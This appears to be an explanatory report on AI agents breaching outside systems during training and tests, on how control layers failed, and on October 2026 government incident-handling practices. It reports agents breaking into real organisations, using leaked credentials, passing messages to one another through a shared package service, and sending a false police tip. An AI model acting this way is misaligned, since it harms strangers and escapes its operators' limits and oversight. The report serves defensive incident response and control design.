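On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as an offline simulation, but according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet.

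Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Withdrawing such a package stops new installations but doesn't undo what the package has already done.

At OpenAI, agents got past existing controls. Anthropic's models had a connection that nobody had meant to leave open, and trying to contact an outside address before each run would probably have revealed it. The models' authority was also based on a false description of the test environment. If a simulation is connected to the internet, permission to attack everything in it becomes permission to attack strangers. The authority record for such a test should name the permitted targets, and the network should block all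 others.

TechRadar also lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, among the outside systems that agents reached during training or testing. It reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, but doesn't say what task the agent had or whether the agent changed anything. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, which TechRadar calls typical, it would have had six days left to save the evidence.

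Other incidents took a similar time to discover or confirm. Nobody noticed for 72 days that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A recovery plan that relies on logs may fail after such a delay because the logs no longer exist.

Writing in TechRadar, an executive at a security company counts roughly 30 disclosed cases at four companies between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive estimates the true number at more than 80. Neither figure can be converted to a rate, because the total number of runs is unknown. The cases also occurred in training runs and tests, some with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI was deliberately testing its models' ability to attack software. They show that such outcomes are possible,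 but not how often an ordinary refund agent would cause one.

### What tighter permissions would have changed

Some of the steps in the Hugging Face case depended on access that OpenAI could have withheld. Others did not.

| Step | Would narrower permissions have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Agents left messages for one another | Probably, if each run had its own package service |
| Agents reached the internet | Probably, if the package service had had no outside connection |
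| Agents used other people's leaked credentials | Only the account holders or the services that accepted them could revoke these |
| Agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about | No, though a second, independent barrier might have contained them |
| Agents kept trying when a task was impossible | No, because permissions limit what an agent can do and not what it tries |

Removing one permission didn't stop the first of these steps. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential, which let them leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw. After OpenAI removed it in July, the agents still communicated using only the access they needed to install packages. The service was not designed to keep its users apart, so giving the agents a narrower login couldn't separate them.

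OpenAI has since removed the package service from these environments and now runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network controls around each machine and around the wider cluster. The two layers should be independent. If the same administrator account controls both, an agent that obtains it can get past both.

Instructions and training affect what an agent tries. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product harness and system prompt could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is a large effect for something an agent can ignore, but it protects less when agents share what they find. Reducing 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would still leave seven, and a single agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials.

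OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the developers hadn't seen.

### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing highly capable agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.

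A law firm's article in the National Law Review sets out the new definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's task limits or means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face.

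The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Leaving a known gap, such as an open connection, until next week may be tolerable if only a determined attacker would find it, but someone should close it before the next run if the agent itself is likely to find it.

Many of the practices match controls described earlier, such as least privilege, a short list of allowed destinations and logs that agents can't alter. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to find messages and credentials left by earlier ones. After an incident, operators should revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild from verified versions, and check that monitoring, shutdown and permission limits work before restarting. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see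 whether the new controls would catch it.

Replaying a past incident is a useful test, but a system can pass it while other routes to the same outcome remain open. On 7 July, OpenAI's rebuilt service might have passed a replay of June's events because the known route to administrator access was closed. Testers should also try to reach the same outcome by every other route they can think of.

The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately planted flaw in the model. The agencies count these as instructed, since an attacker directed them. The distinction helps a laboratory tell whether an agent departed from its task on its own or was hijacked. TechRadar objects that the distinction leaves a blind spot for companies that use agents. It also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but not the accounts and tokens through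 which a deployed agent acts.

Both objections matter for the retailer, although the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Prompt injection is one of the refund agent's main risks, and a customer whose money or address has gone to a stranger is harmed just as much when the agent was following hidden instructions. The retailer should therefore record any outcome outside A as an incident, whatever caused it. It should also record each serious attempt that a control blocked as a near-miss, and include the route the agent tried so that the testers can add it to their list.
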